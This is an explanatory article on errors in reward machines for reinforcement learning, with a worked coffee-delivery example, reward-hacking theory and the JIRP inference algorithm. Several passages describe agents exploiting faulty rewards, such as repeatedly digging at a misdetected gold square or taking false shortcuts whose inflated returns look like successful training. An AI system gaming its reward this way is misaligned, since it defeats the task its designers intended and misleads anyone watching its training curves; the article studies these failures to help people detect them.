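# Errors in reward machines learned from traces or written by language models

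## What a reward machine is and how it can be wrong

A reward machine is a small finite-state automaton that determines how much reward a reinforcement learning agent receives. It reads high-level events, such as "the agent has picked up the coffee" or "the agent is at the office", moves between states in response, and outputs a number at each step. The agent learns by trial and error to maximize the sum of these numbers. Unlike an ordinary reward function, the automaton has memory, so the same step can earn a reward or nothing depending on what happened before it.

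*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines as a way to specify tasks. At first people wrote them by hand. From about 2019 researchers also began to infer them from the agent's own experience, as in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019). Since about 2024 language models have written them from task descriptions. An early example is LARL-RM, the algorithm in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

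### Rewards, discounting and optimal policies

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function p(s'|s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a, s') for each step. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action but not on how the agent got there.

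A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35. An agent that earns 1 for finishing a task and nothing otherwise therefore prefers to finish quickly.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy achieves the highest expected discounted sum of rewards from every state, and there may be several. Some errors in a reward make an optimal policy harder to find without changing which policies are optimal. Others change which policies are optimal, so more training only makes the agent better at the wrong task.

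### The definition, and an errand for coffee

The standard example comes from *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020). An agent in an office laid out as a grid has to fetch coffee and take it to a particular room without stepping on and breaking any decorations. No function of the agent's position alone can express this task, because reaching the room should give a reward of 1 if the agent has the coffee and 0 if it doesn't.

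Published definitions of a reward machine differ slightly. The one that Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) use in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* is convenient here because it separates success from failure. Their machine is a tuple ⟨U, P, δᵤ, δᵣ, u₀, u_A, u_R⟩, where

- U is a finite set of machine states;
- P is a finite set of propositions, the high-level events that may hold at a step (coffee, office, decoration);
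- δᵤ : U × 2^P → U is the transition function, which takes the current machine state and the set of propositions that hold now, and returns the next machine state;
- δᵣ : U × U → ℝ gives the reward for moving from one machine state to another;
- u₀ is the initial state, u_A the accepting state (task completed) and u_R the rejecting state (task failed beyond repair).

Toro Icarte and colleagues instead use a single set of terminal states for both good and bad endings, and they also allow the reward to depend on the environment's state and the agent's action. Under either definition, the machine has finite memory and can distinguish only histories that regular expressions can distinguish. It can record that the agent has visited a room, or visited it twice, but it cannot keep an unlimited count of visits.

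The automaton takes a label as input at each step, not the grid itself. A separate component, the labelling function L : S × A × S → 2^P, maps each step in the environment to its label, the set of propositions that hold at that step. A trace is the sequence of labels in an episode, usually together with the rewards.

For the coffee errand four machine states suffice. In u₀ the agent has no coffee. The label {coffee} moves the machine to u₁, with reward 0. In u₁, the label {office} moves it to u_A, with reward 1. From either u₀ or u₁ the label {decoration} leads to u_R, with reward 0. Any other label leaves the machine where it is. Parac and colleagues give a five-label walk, which runs as follows:

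| Agent's cell | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6), the start | {} | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| (3, 6) | {coffee} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| (4, 6) | {} | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| (4, 5) | {} | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| (4, 4) | {office} | u₁ → u_A | 1 |

Had the agent gone straight down to the office, the machine would have read {office} in u₀, stayed there and paid nothing.

Parac and colleagues sort traces by the episode's actual outcome. A goal trace ends in success, a dead-end trace in failure, and an incomplete trace in neither. They count a machine as valid for a trace if it finishes in the accepting state on a goal trace, the rejecting state on a dead-end trace, or any other state on an incomplete trace. This checks only the machine's final state, so a machine could pass on every trace and still give the wrong rewards along the way.

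### Product states

The agent in the table stands on cell (4, 6) twice. The first time it should go left for the coffee, and the second time it should go down to the office. A policy based only on the cell cannot reliably do both, but adding the machine state makes this possible because it distinguishes ((4, 6), u₀) from ((4, 6), u₁). A pair of environment state and machine state is called a product state.

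The product states (s, u) form a Markov decision process. When the agent takes action a in (s, u), the environment moves to s' with probability p(s'|s, a), and the machine moves deterministically to u' = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s')). The machine reward depends only on this step, because u records the relevant history. Algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state from experience, therefore work on these pairs as they do on ordinary states.

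The machine's own reward is Markovian on product states for any automaton, since the automaton computes it from u and the current step. The environment's reward, which defines the true task where it exists, is Markovian on product states only if the machine's states record enough of the history. Suppose we merge u₀ and u₁ into one state. Each arrival at the office now looks like the same product state to the agent, but the environment sometimes gives a reward of 1 and sometimes 0, so the agent can learn only an average.

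Xu and colleagues define a correct machine as one that encodes the reward function: for every trajectory in the environment, feeding the trajectory's labels to the machine yields exactly the sequence of rewards that the environment gives. This is stricter than validity in the sense above, because every reward has to match. More than one automaton can still meet the definition. Two machines with different states and arrows can be trace-equivalent, meaning that they give the same outputs on every possible trace. This can happen when one has redundant states. Xu and colleagues also point out that two machines that encode the same reward function can give different outputs on label sequences that the environment never produces. If the coffee machine and the office are never in the same cell, the automaton's response to the label {coffee, office} doesn't affect whether it is correct.

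A reward machine is wrong if it gives the wrong output on some trace that can occur in its environment. Correctness therefore depends on the environment as well as the automaton, and a machine that is right on one floor plan may be wrong on another.

### Errors in the automaton

Six kinds of error will cover most of what goes wrong, and the office can illustrate them all.

- A missing progress transition: the arrow from u₀ to u₁ is absent. The agent fetches the coffee, the machine stays in u₀, and delivery earns nothing.
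- A missing failure transition: the arrow from u₁ to u_R is absent. The agent can now carry the coffee over the decorations and still collect its 1.
- Wrong order: the machine waits for the office first and the coffee second, so it rewards an agent that visits the office empty-handed and then goes for coffee.
- Needless order: the task is to deliver both coffee and mail, in any order, and the machine insists on coffee first. What it accepts is a genuine success, but it refuses other successes that may be quicker.
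- A spurious accepting state: the machine counts the task as completed when it isn't, for instance as soon as the agent picks up the coffee.
- A wrong reward value: the states and arrows are right but a number is not, say 5 for entering the rejecting state.

How much each error costs depends on the distances in the grid and on the discount factor.

Needless ordering of subgoals occurs in ordinary practice. Toro Icarte and colleagues borrowed ten tasks in a Minecraft-like world from earlier work that wrote every task as a fixed sequence of subgoals. To make a bridge, for example, the agent had to get iron, then get wood, then use the factory. The iron doesn't need to come first, and Toro Icarte and colleagues removed such orderings when they turned the tasks into reward machines. A person or language model translating a numbered list of instructions into an automaton can easily leave them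 in.

Language models have made similar errors when writing ordinary state machines for software. *Structure- and Event-Driven Frameworks for State Machine Modeling with Large Language Models* (2026) compared generated machines with reference solutions. On transitions, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.52, which means that about a third of the transitions it wrote were wrong and it left out nearly half of those it should have written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, but precision was often higher than recall for both models, meaning that they left out more transitions than they wrongly added. Both models date from 2024 and the machines had no rewards, so these rates are weak evidence about reward machines today. The tendency to omit transitions still matters, because a missing failure transition is hard to notice when the agent trains well and its rewards look normal.

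*RealEmbedBench* (2026), a benchmark of embedded software tasks, includes an example of steps in the wrong order. The generated code moved to its disconnected state more or less unconditionally and only then checked whether this was the first connection. It should have checked before moving. All the relevant states and conditions were present, so a reviewer who checked for each one in the specification would have found nothing missing.

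### Errors in the labels

Even when the automaton is correct, wrong labels can put the agent in the wrong machine state. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a mining robot that earns a reward of 1 for digging up gold and delivering it to a depot. The robot can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. At one cell that holds pyrite, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to gold. If it counts any probability above 0.5 as true, it labels digging there {gold}, and the machine moves to the state that means "has gold". Each machine state depends on the previous one, so a single wrong label can leave the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the episode.

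In principle, we can tell the two kinds of error apart by running the automaton on the true labels. If its output is still wrong, the error is in the automaton. If the output is now correct, the error was in the labelling function. *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023) isolates labelling errors in its experiments. The agents had perfect, hand-made reward machines and trained without noise until they performed optimally. The experimenters then corrupted the labels, altering one randomly chosen observation in a label with a set probability, so that any loss in performance came from the labels alone.

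In practice, labelling errors and errors in the automaton are hard to separate. An agent can learn to exploit a labelling error much as it would exploit a faulty automaton. In the gridworld experiments of *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), some agents exploited an unreliable gold detector by digging in the same square repeatedly, although the reward machine was right. When an algorithm infers the machine from traces, bad labels can also corrupt the automaton, and Parac and colleagues state that errors in detecting events lead to incorrect machines. However, the automaton's structure can limit the effect of a bad label. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) gives the example of a drawer that the agent must unlock before opening. If the machine has an "unlocked" state on the way to "open", a false report of an open drawer cannot move it directly from its initial state to acceptance.

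### Four uses of a machine

The same faulty reward machine can ruin training in one set-up and be nearly harmless in another, depending on how the training algorithm uses its output.

The reward machine may supply the whole reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues first used reward machines this way, and RM-VLM does the same. In RM-VLM, a language model writes the automaton, a vision-language model labels images, and the environment gives no reward. Training then favours whatever policy is optimal for the machine, with no outside reward to counteract a wrong transition.

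Or the machine may serve only as memory while the environment pays. In the algorithm of Xu and colleagues, the agent conditions its actions on the state of a hypothesised machine, but the reward for the step it has just taken is the one it observed. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) uses memory of this kind for partially observable tasks, where the agent cannot see everything that matters: it looks for a machine that splits the task into pieces, each of which a policy without memory can solve. A wrong machine here is a bad memory. It may leave the agent unable to tell apart situations that call for different actions, but it doesn't redefine success, and the environment's payments will sometimes contradict it. An observed trace that does so is a counterexample, and Xu and colleagues use counterexamples to infer a better machine. (Their algorithm isn't a pure case. At each step it also updates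 its estimates for the machine states that the agent is not in, and for those updates it has to take the reward from the hypothesised machine.)

A third arrangement adds the machine reward to the environment reward. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) trains agents on the sum R_total = R + R_RM, where a language model has written both the automaton and the code of the labelling function. In its Minecraft-like task, the environment gives a reward only for the final diamond, which an unaided agent hardly ever reaches, and the machine adds rewards for intermediate steps such as gathering wood, stone and iron. The sum still includes the true reward, but if the machine gives enough reward for the wrong behaviour, the policy that maximises the sum is no longer the best one for the task.

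The most cautious use takes from the machine only a potential, which is a number Φ(s) assigned to each state. At every step from s to s' the agent receives an extra shaping reward

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

on top of whatever reward it already had. With a reward machine, s here stands for a product state, so the potential can rise as the machine advances. Suppose the potential is 0.5 in u₁ and 0 everywhere else, and γ = 0.9. Picking up the coffee earns 0.45. Each further step with the coffee costs 0.05, and delivering it costs 0.5, since the potential drops back to 0. Discounted to the moment of the pickup, these payments cancel exactly, however long the walk. A plain bonus of 0.45 for the pickup, of the sort one might add in the third arrangement, would have stayed in the agent's pocket.

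Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping rewards of this form leave the set of optimal policies unchanged, a guarantee called policy invariance. They also traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to extra rewards that did not have this form. The theorem holds even if the potential Φ is poorly chosen, which makes it attractive for machines that may be wrong. A poor Φ can slow learning, but it cannot make a bad policy optimal. However, Φ must be a single fixed function of the state and, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note, must have the same value in all terminal states, including failures. Shaping preserves the optimal policies of whichever reward it is added to. Shaping the environment reward with a faulty potential therefore leaves the true task intact, but shaping a faulty machine's reward preserves the optimal policies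 of that faulty machine.

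## One delivery task and five faulty machines

To work out what each error in a reward machine costs, we have to fix the distances and the discount factor. The example here is invented for that purpose, and its numbers come from no published experiment. An agent has to fetch coffee and take it to the office without breaking a decoration. It walks through a small building with five corridors:

| Corridor | Steps |
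|---|---|
| Start to junction | 1 |
| Junction to coffee machine | 3 |
| Junction to office | 3 |
| Start to office | 3 |
| Coffee machine to office, over the decoration | 4 |

The decoration stands in the middle of the last corridor, two steps from either end. From the start, the coffee machine is 4 steps away and the office 3. From the coffee machine to the office it is 6 steps through the junction, or 4 over the decoration. (The building can't be a square grid. On a grid every round trip takes an even number of steps, and the trip from start to coffee to office and back takes 4 + 6 + 3 = 13.)

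The environment gives a reward of 1 on the step that delivers the coffee and 0 on all others. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no discount on the first step, a delivery on step n gives a return of 0.9^(n−1). The correct machine is the four-state one for the coffee errand. The best policy under it walks 4 steps to the coffee and 6 steps round to the office, so it delivers on step 10 and gets a return of 0.9^9, or 0.387, the highest true return any policy can get in this building.

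### The machine as the whole reward

Suppose the agent receives only the machine reward, and the episode ends when the machine reaches its accepting or rejecting state. Each machine below has one error.

*Spurious acceptance.* The label {office} leads from u₀ straight to the accepting state, with a reward of 1. The best policy goes directly to the office and arrives on step 3. Its machine return is 0.81, but its true return is 0 because it arrives without coffee.

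The reversed-order machine requires the office first and the coffee second. Its best policy takes 3 steps to the office and then 6 to the coffee machine, which gives a machine return of 0.430 and a true return of 0.

*Missing failure transition.* The machine has no arrow from u₁ to the rejecting state, so an agent with coffee can walk over the decoration. That cuts the trip to 8 steps and raises the machine return to 0.478. The true return is again 0.

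*Missing progress transition.* The arrow from u₀ to u₁ is missing, so no behaviour earns a reward and every policy has a return of 0. The agent's final policy therefore depends on its initial settings and random exploration.

*Needless order.* This example uses a variant of the task in which the agent must visit both the coffee machine and the office, in either order. The best policy under the true reward goes to the office first and finishes in 9 steps, for a return of 0.430. If the reward machine accepts only coffee first, the best route takes 10 steps. The agent still completes the task, but its true return is 0.387.

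| Machine | Best policy under it | Steps | Machine return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Coffee, then round to the office | 10 | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Spurious acceptance | Straight to the office | 3 | 0.810 | 0 |
| Reversed order | Office, then coffee | 9 | 0.430 | 0 |
| Missing failure transition | Coffee, then over the decoration | 8 | 0.478 | 0 |
| Missing progress transition | All policies tie | – | 0 | Not determined |
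| Needless order (task variant) | Coffee, then round to the office | 10 | 0.387 | 0.387 (best possible: 0.430) |

The three machines that ruin the task all produce a higher machine return than the correct one. Someone who watched only the training curve would think these runs had gone better than usual. Only the missing progress transition looks like an obvious failure, with a flat line at zero, but a correct machine produces the same curve when the task is too hard to complete by exploration.

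An algorithm that exploits the machine's structure can make that flat line more confusing. Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines, in which the agent also learns, after each step, from what would have happened had the machine been in each of its other states. Here, it would teach the agent how to get to the office from any location in state u₁. The agent's value estimates for u₁ would look normal, even though it can never enter that state.

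### Over-permissive and over-restrictive machines

The validity test of Parac and colleagues suggests a way to sort these errors. A machine is over-permissive if it accepts some trace on which the agent hasn't done the task, and over-restrictive if it fails to accept some trace on which the agent has done it. Spurious acceptance and the missing failure transition make a machine over-permissive, while the missing progress transition and the needless order make it over-restrictive. The reversed machine is both, since it accepts office-then-coffee but not coffee-then-office.

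If the machine is missing an arrow that should lead towards success, the agent loses a success, and if the missing arrow should lead to failure, the agent gains a false success. This happens because, by convention, an event without its own arrow leaves the machine in its current state. The prompt that Creus Castanyer and colleagues give to the language model that reviews their machines requires all irrelevant events in a state to share a single "else" loop of this kind.

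An over-permissive machine doesn't always mislead the agent. The machine with spurious acceptance accepts the real 10-step delivery as well as the 3-step empty-handed walk, and the agent prefers the walk only because discounting favours shorter routes. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives*, Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2022) use episodes of bounded length without discounting. The agent receives a fixed reward d on entering an accepting state and 0 otherwise, so a policy's expected return is d times the probability that the automaton accepts. They prove from this that a policy with a higher return is also more likely to satisfy the automaton, but the proof applies to the automaton as written, including its mistakes. In the invented building, both routes satisfy the faulty machine with certainty, so without discounting both would return d, and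 the agent would learn one or the other by chance.

With discounting, a false success does harm when it takes fewer steps to reach than the real one. It usually takes fewer, because a false success typically leaves out part of the work.

The reversed machine is worse in this respect, because a correct delivery earns no reward under it. To satisfy it after delivering the coffee, the agent would have to walk back to the coffee machine. That route takes 16 steps in all and earns a return of 0.206 under the reversed machine, compared with 0.430 for doing the task in the wrong order.

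Experiments with noisy rewards also suggest that over-permissive errors are more dangerous. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) randomly flipped some of the rewards given to an agent learning to reach goals. Performance dropped sharply as the rate of false positives rose, while the agent tolerated false negatives much better. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found the same asymmetry in language models that train on rewards they compute themselves. With the total amount of error held equal, errors that over-rewarded did much more damage. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) adds some theoretical support by deriving an upper bound on the bias that rewards from vision-language models introduce. False positives raise this bound, while false negatives do not change it.

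These results don't transfer directly to automata. When false negatives are random, the agent still receives the reward for some successes and can learn from those. A missing transition withholds the reward every time, so the missing progress transition, which produces only false negatives, leaves the agent with no reward signal.

### What a needless order costs

In the invented building, the loss from a needless order is only 0.043. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) studied this error in a Minecraft-like world and found that the loss varies a lot. One of the tasks is again to build a bridge. The agent can make an iron bridge in the factory or a rope bridge from wood and grass in a toolshed. A machine can encode one fixed sequence of these steps, one plan with only the necessary ordering, or every plan that reaches the goal.

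They prove that the optimal policy under the all-plans machine is at least as good, from every starting state, as the optimal policy under a single partially ordered plan, which in turn is at least as good as under a single sequence. The argument is one of inclusion: any behaviour that completes the narrower machine also completes the wider one, so widening the machine can only add options. (All the added plans really do achieve the goal. "Maximally permissive" here means free of needless restrictions, and has nothing to do with false successes.)

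The same inclusion explains the pattern in the table. If a machine accepts everything the correct machine accepts and more, and gives the same reward, its best return can't be lower than 0.387. If it accepts only part of what the correct machine accepts, its best return can't be higher than that.

Varricchione and colleagues trained agents for 10 million steps on each of ten maps per task. On one map, where the agent had to obtain either gold or a gem, the agent with all plans available and the agent whose machine encoded only the gem plan both fetched the gem in 60 steps. An agent restricted to reaching the gold by a rope bridge needed 63 steps, and one restricted to the iron bridge still couldn't complete the task when training ended. So even on a single map, a needless restriction can add three steps or leave the agent unable to complete the task after training, depending on which plan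 the machine encodes. The theorem compares optimal policies, so it doesn't explain the iron-bridge agent's failure. A plausible explanation is that the required route was so long that the agent rarely found the reward.

In all three tasks, the agent with the all-plans machine converged more slowly than the others because it had more alternatives to explore. A machine can also be too restrictive because its propositions lack a needed event. If there is no event for gathering grass, no machine built from those propositions can include the rope bridge, whatever its transitions.

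### The machine as a bonus on top of the true reward

Now suppose the environment gives a reward of 1 for a delivery, and a faulty machine adds a bonus b when the agent reaches the office without coffee. ARM-FM adds machine reward to task reward in this way. Because the agent still receives the true reward, a small enough bonus does not change the optimal policy, and we can calculate the threshold.

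Suppose the machine pays the bonus once and the episode goes on. To collect both rewards, the agent walks 3 steps to the office, 6 to the coffee machine and 6 back to the office. The bonus arrives on step 3 and the delivery on step 15, so this detour beats the direct delivery if

0.81b + 0.9^14 > 0.9^9, that is, 0.81b + 0.229 > 0.387,

which holds once b exceeds about 0.196. Below that the bonus has no effect on the optimal policy. Just above it, the agent still delivers the coffee but does so five steps late, and its true return falls from 0.387 to 0.229.

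If the machine ends the episode when it gives the bonus, the agent has to give up the delivery to get it. The condition becomes 0.81b > 0.387, so b must exceed about 0.478. The bonus must be larger for this version to go wrong, but when it does, the true return is 0.

A bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly is more dangerous than either. The agent can step out of the office and back in, earning b every two steps until the episode ends. With no time limit, these bonuses add up to 0.81b/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.26b. Once b exceeds about 0.091, they are worth more than the delivery, and the agent never fetches the coffee.

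A smaller bonus is enough to spoil a longer task. If we triple every distance in the building, the direct delivery takes 30 steps and is worth 0.047, and the threshold for the one-time bonus falls from 0.196 to about 0.087. This matters because people add intermediate rewards mainly to long tasks, where the agent would otherwise rarely receive a reward.

Even a bonus on a correct transition can change the agent's route. With a second coffee machine 5 steps from the start and 3 from the office, the best delivery uses that machine and takes 8 steps. A bonus for picking up coffee favours the first machine, because the agent reaches it one step sooner. The agent switches to it only if the bonus exceeds about 1.25, which is more than the reward for the whole task.

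The hierarchical method of Toro Icarte and colleagues has no such margin. It trains a separate policy for each transition of the machine, rewards that policy for making the transition, and stops it there. Training for the coffee policy therefore never includes the walk that follows. In their office map, even with a correct machine, this policy learns to go to the closest coffee station, which lies on a worse route overall. A reward equal to the change in a potential, instead of a flat bonus, is meant to avoid this kind of distortion.

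### The machine as memory only

In the last arrangement, the environment supplies all the reward and decides when the episode ends. The agent uses the machine state only as a record of what has happened. A false success in the machine therefore produces no reward, but a missing state can still make the optimal policy impossible to express.

The reward machine with the missing progress transition stays in u₀ throughout, so the agent can choose its actions based only on its position. The optimal route uses the corridor between the junction and the coffee machine in both directions. In the middle of that corridor, the agent should walk towards the coffee machine before it has coffee and away from it afterwards. A policy that assigns one action to each position can't do both. The only other route from the coffee machine crosses the decoration, so every such policy has a true return of 0. More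 training won't help, because the agent can't represent a policy that would succeed.

Choosing at random helps a little. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at the junction and at both positions inside the corridor to decide whether to go towards the coffee machine or the office. If it reaches the office without coffee, it returns by way of the start. It will eventually deliver the coffee, and its expected return is about 0.055, a seventh of what it would get with one extra bit of memory.

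Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan showed in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that losses of this kind have no upper limit. Their example has two states that look identical to the agent and two actions. In each state, one action earns R and moves the agent to the other state, where the same action earns −R. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that can tell the states apart earns a discounted total of 10. The best fixed action earns 1 once and −1 at every step after that, for a total of −8, and choosing between the actions by coin toss averages 0. The gap between the first agent and the other two grows in proportion to R.

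*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) considers pairs of histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident decisions. It proves that if an agent's average shortfall on such pairs is low enough, its memory can't treat the two histories as the same in many of them. In the middle of the corridor, "before coffee" and "after coffee" are such a pair. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) has a similar example in which a mistake has worse consequences. The agent must visit a toilet, for which it needs a key, and then sit on a sofa in another room. The agent can't tell from its current area whether it has done the earlier steps, and if it sits down too soon, the episode ends without a reward.

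The other faulty machines do surprisingly well as memories, provided that their accepting states don't end the episode:

- With spurious acceptance or a missing failure transition, the machine still moves from u₀ to u₁ at the coffee machine. That is all the memory the agent needs, and it can reach the full 0.387.
- The reversed machine ignores the coffee until the agent has been to the office. The agent can get round this by going to the office first, so that the machine then registers the coffee. This takes 15 steps and returns 0.229.
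- The needless order costs nothing. The 9-step route of the task variant never passes the same position twice, so the agent needs no memory to follow it.

So the machine that was most attractive to exploit when used as a reward, with a return of 0.81 for doing nothing useful, is harmless when used as a memory.

A machine can also get every reward right and be useless as a memory. *Learning Reward Machines* illustrates this with a three-room building. A button in one room makes a cookie appear in one of the other two, at random, and the agent sees only the room it is in. The smallest machine that predicts the rewards correctly outputs a reward of 1 whenever the agent eats a cookie, and stores nothing about earlier events. A machine with three states outputs the same rewards but also records whether the agent should press the button, look in the blue room or go to the green one, which is enough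 memory for an optimal policy.

### When an error changes the ranking

Most of these results follow from two rules. When the machine supplies reward, an error matters only if it changes how total reward ranks the behaviours the agent can carry out. The ranking stays correct when the machine supplies memory, but an error matters if it leaves the agent unable to carry out the best behaviours.

Many errors pass this test. A machine that gives a reward of 5 for a delivery instead of 1 multiplies every return by five and leaves their order unchanged. The missing failure transition is harmless if the route over the decoration is not a shortcut. If that corridor were 7 steps long, the trip across it would take 11 steps and have a return of 0.349, so the agent would go around.

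A wrong reward for failure also changes the optimal policy only above a threshold. The agent can reach the decoration from the start in 5 steps by going through the office. If the machine gives a reward of c for breaking the decoration, that reward is worth 0.656c at the start, which is below 0.387 when c is under about 0.59. The machine that gives 5 for entering the rejecting state is far above this threshold. A machine that mistakenly gives 0.3 has the same optimal policy as the correct one.

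Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give a stricter version of the rule in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two reward functions hackable relative to a set of policies if the functions rank some pair of those policies in opposite ways. They consider all pairs, not just the best policy, because training often stops at a policy that isn't optimal.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room is truly worth 1. If the reward leaves out only the kitchen, no cleaning plan scores higher than a truly better one. If it leaves out the bedroom too, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two are worth more together.

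The example depends on the robot choosing from a finite list of plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that once all randomised policies are allowed, the only pairs of rewards that can't be hacked are those that rank all policies the same way and those in which one reward is trivial, meaning that it values all policies equally. The machine with the missing progress transition is trivial in this sense, so it can't be hacked, but it also gives the robot nothing to learn from.

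A machine that gives a reward of 0.3 for breaking the decoration is hackable by their standard, even though its optimal policy is correct. Breaking the decoration then yields a return of 0.197, which is more than the return from a delivery that takes 17 or more steps. An agent that has so far found only deliveries that slow would do better by breaking the decoration, and it may settle on that before it finds the 10-step route.

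Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse this sort of trap for policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy towards actions that receive above-average reward. They prove that outputs with a mediocre reward can stall the policy for an arbitrarily long time if the policy initially produces them more often than the best ones. Giving a bad output too much reward can therefore slow training even when the best output still receives the most.

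Some errors help. If the reward function wrongly gives a mediocre output a low reward, the policy avoids getting stuck there and may improve faster than it would under the true reward. An over-restrictive machine could have the same effect by rejecting a slow but successful delivery. This is an extrapolation, because the theory covers a single choice among outputs and a simple class of policies, while a delivery involves a sequence of choices.

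## The smallest machine that fits the traces: the JIRP algorithm

Joint inference of reward machines and policies (JIRP) uses the agent's experience to correct the machine, whereas the faulty machines in the delivery task stayed fixed. Xu and colleagues proposed it in 2019 and published it at a planning conference in 2020. JIRP begins with no information about the true reward machine. It trains the agent with a guess and infers a new one whenever an episode's rewards contradict it. Each new guess is a smallest machine that fits all the contradicting episodes found so far, and this preference for small machines causes many of JIRP's errors.

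### One round of the algorithm

JIRP keeps a hypothesis machine, a table of Q-values (estimates of the discounted reward that follows each action) for each machine state, and a set of stored traces called the sample, which starts empty. Each episode goes as follows.

1. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps. It usually takes the action with the highest Q-value for the current machine state, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random.
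2. After each step, the agent updates the Q-values for every machine state, using the observed reward for the current one and the hypothesis's reward for the others.
3. When the episode ends, JIRP runs the hypothesis on the episode's labels and compares the output with the observed rewards. If they match, JIRP discards the trace.
4. If they differ at any step, the trace is a counterexample. JIRP adds it to the sample and infers a new hypothesis, which must have as few states as possible and reproduce every reward in every stored trace.
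5. The basic version then resets all the Q-values. A refined version first copies over those that are still useful.

The inference in step 4 is hard. Deciding whether any machine with at most k states fits a sample is NP-complete, so there is no known method that is fast on all large samples. Xu and colleagues turn the problem into a logical formula that has a solution exactly when a k-state machine fits. They give this formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy it. They start with k = 1 and add a state each time the solver finds no solution, so the first solution describes a smallest machine. (LARL-RM adds advice from a language model as a further constraint on this search.)

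For step 5, Xu and colleagues call two states equivalent if their machines, started from those states, output the same rewards on every label sequence. Optimal Q-values depend only on what happens from a state onwards, so they are the same for equivalent states, and JIRP can copy its estimates from the old machine to the new one. If a revision corrects an early stage of a task, the agent can therefore keep what it has learned about later stages. (Any shaping rewards computed from the hypothesis would also change at a revision, which creates problems of its own.)

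### How minimality produces errors

A smallest machine separates two histories only when the stored traces require it. Neider (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines*, lists four traces that illustrate this. The sequences A, B, C, D and A, B, B, C, D earn 1, while A, D and A, C, D earn −1. A machine with two states can fit all four, because it only has to track whether B has occurred. If the real task also requires C, this machine wrongly gives 1 for A, B, D, and none of the four traces contradicts it.

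In the delivery task, suppose the environment gives a reward of 1 for the first delivery and 0 after that, and that no delivery counts once the agent has broken the decoration. Episodes continue to a fixed length even after a success or a failure. Every later reward is 0 in both cases, so JIRP doesn't need separate states for them. The smallest correct machine therefore has three states instead of four: u₀ (no coffee), u₁ (coffee) and u₂ (episode decided).

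For brevity, this example assumes that blank labels never change the machine's state and that the solver chooses a loop with reward 0 wherever the traces allow one. The first hypothesis has a single state and always outputs 0. The table shows one possible series of counterexamples.

| Counterexample | Rewards | States in new machine | An error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, office | 0, 1 | 1 | Any arrival at the office earns 1 |
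| office | 0 | 2 | After one coffee, every visit to the office earns 1 |
| coffee, office, office | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | Every further delivery earns 1 |
| coffee, office, coffee, office | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | Breaking the decoration has no effect |
| coffee, decoration, office | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | Breaking the decoration only costs the agent its coffee |
| coffee, decoration, coffee, office | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | Breaking the decoration before getting coffee has no effect |
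| office, decoration, coffee, office | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | None |

The first revision produces spurious acceptance. The agent has probably walked into the office without coffee many times before its first delivery, but those visits earned the 0 that the first hypothesis predicted, so JIRP discarded their traces. The new machine contradicts these earlier episodes. It also has only one state, so it lacks the memory that a delivery requires.

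The second counterexample forces a separate state for "has coffee", because arriving at the office must now earn 1 with coffee and 0 without it. The fourth forces another state, because after a delivery the machine can't be in u₁, where arriving at the office earns 1, or back in u₀, where getting another coffee and returning to the office would earn 1.

After the fifth trace, the solver can send the machine to either u₀ or u₂ when the agent breaks the decoration with coffee in hand, because the office earns 0 from both. The table covers the case where the solver picks u₀, which is the wrong state. This merges "has broken the decoration" with "has not started yet", and the solver needs another trace to separate them.

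The last revision changes only what happens when the agent breaks the decoration in u₀. Since u₁ never leads back to u₀, the new u₁ is equivalent to the old one, and the agent keeps what it has learned about carrying coffee to the office. The fifth counterexample changes u₁, and u₀ leads to u₁, so neither state keeps its Q-values.

### The convergence theorem

Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP almost surely converges to an optimal policy in the limit if every episode lasts at least

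2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1

steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| is the number of states in the machine that encodes the true reward.

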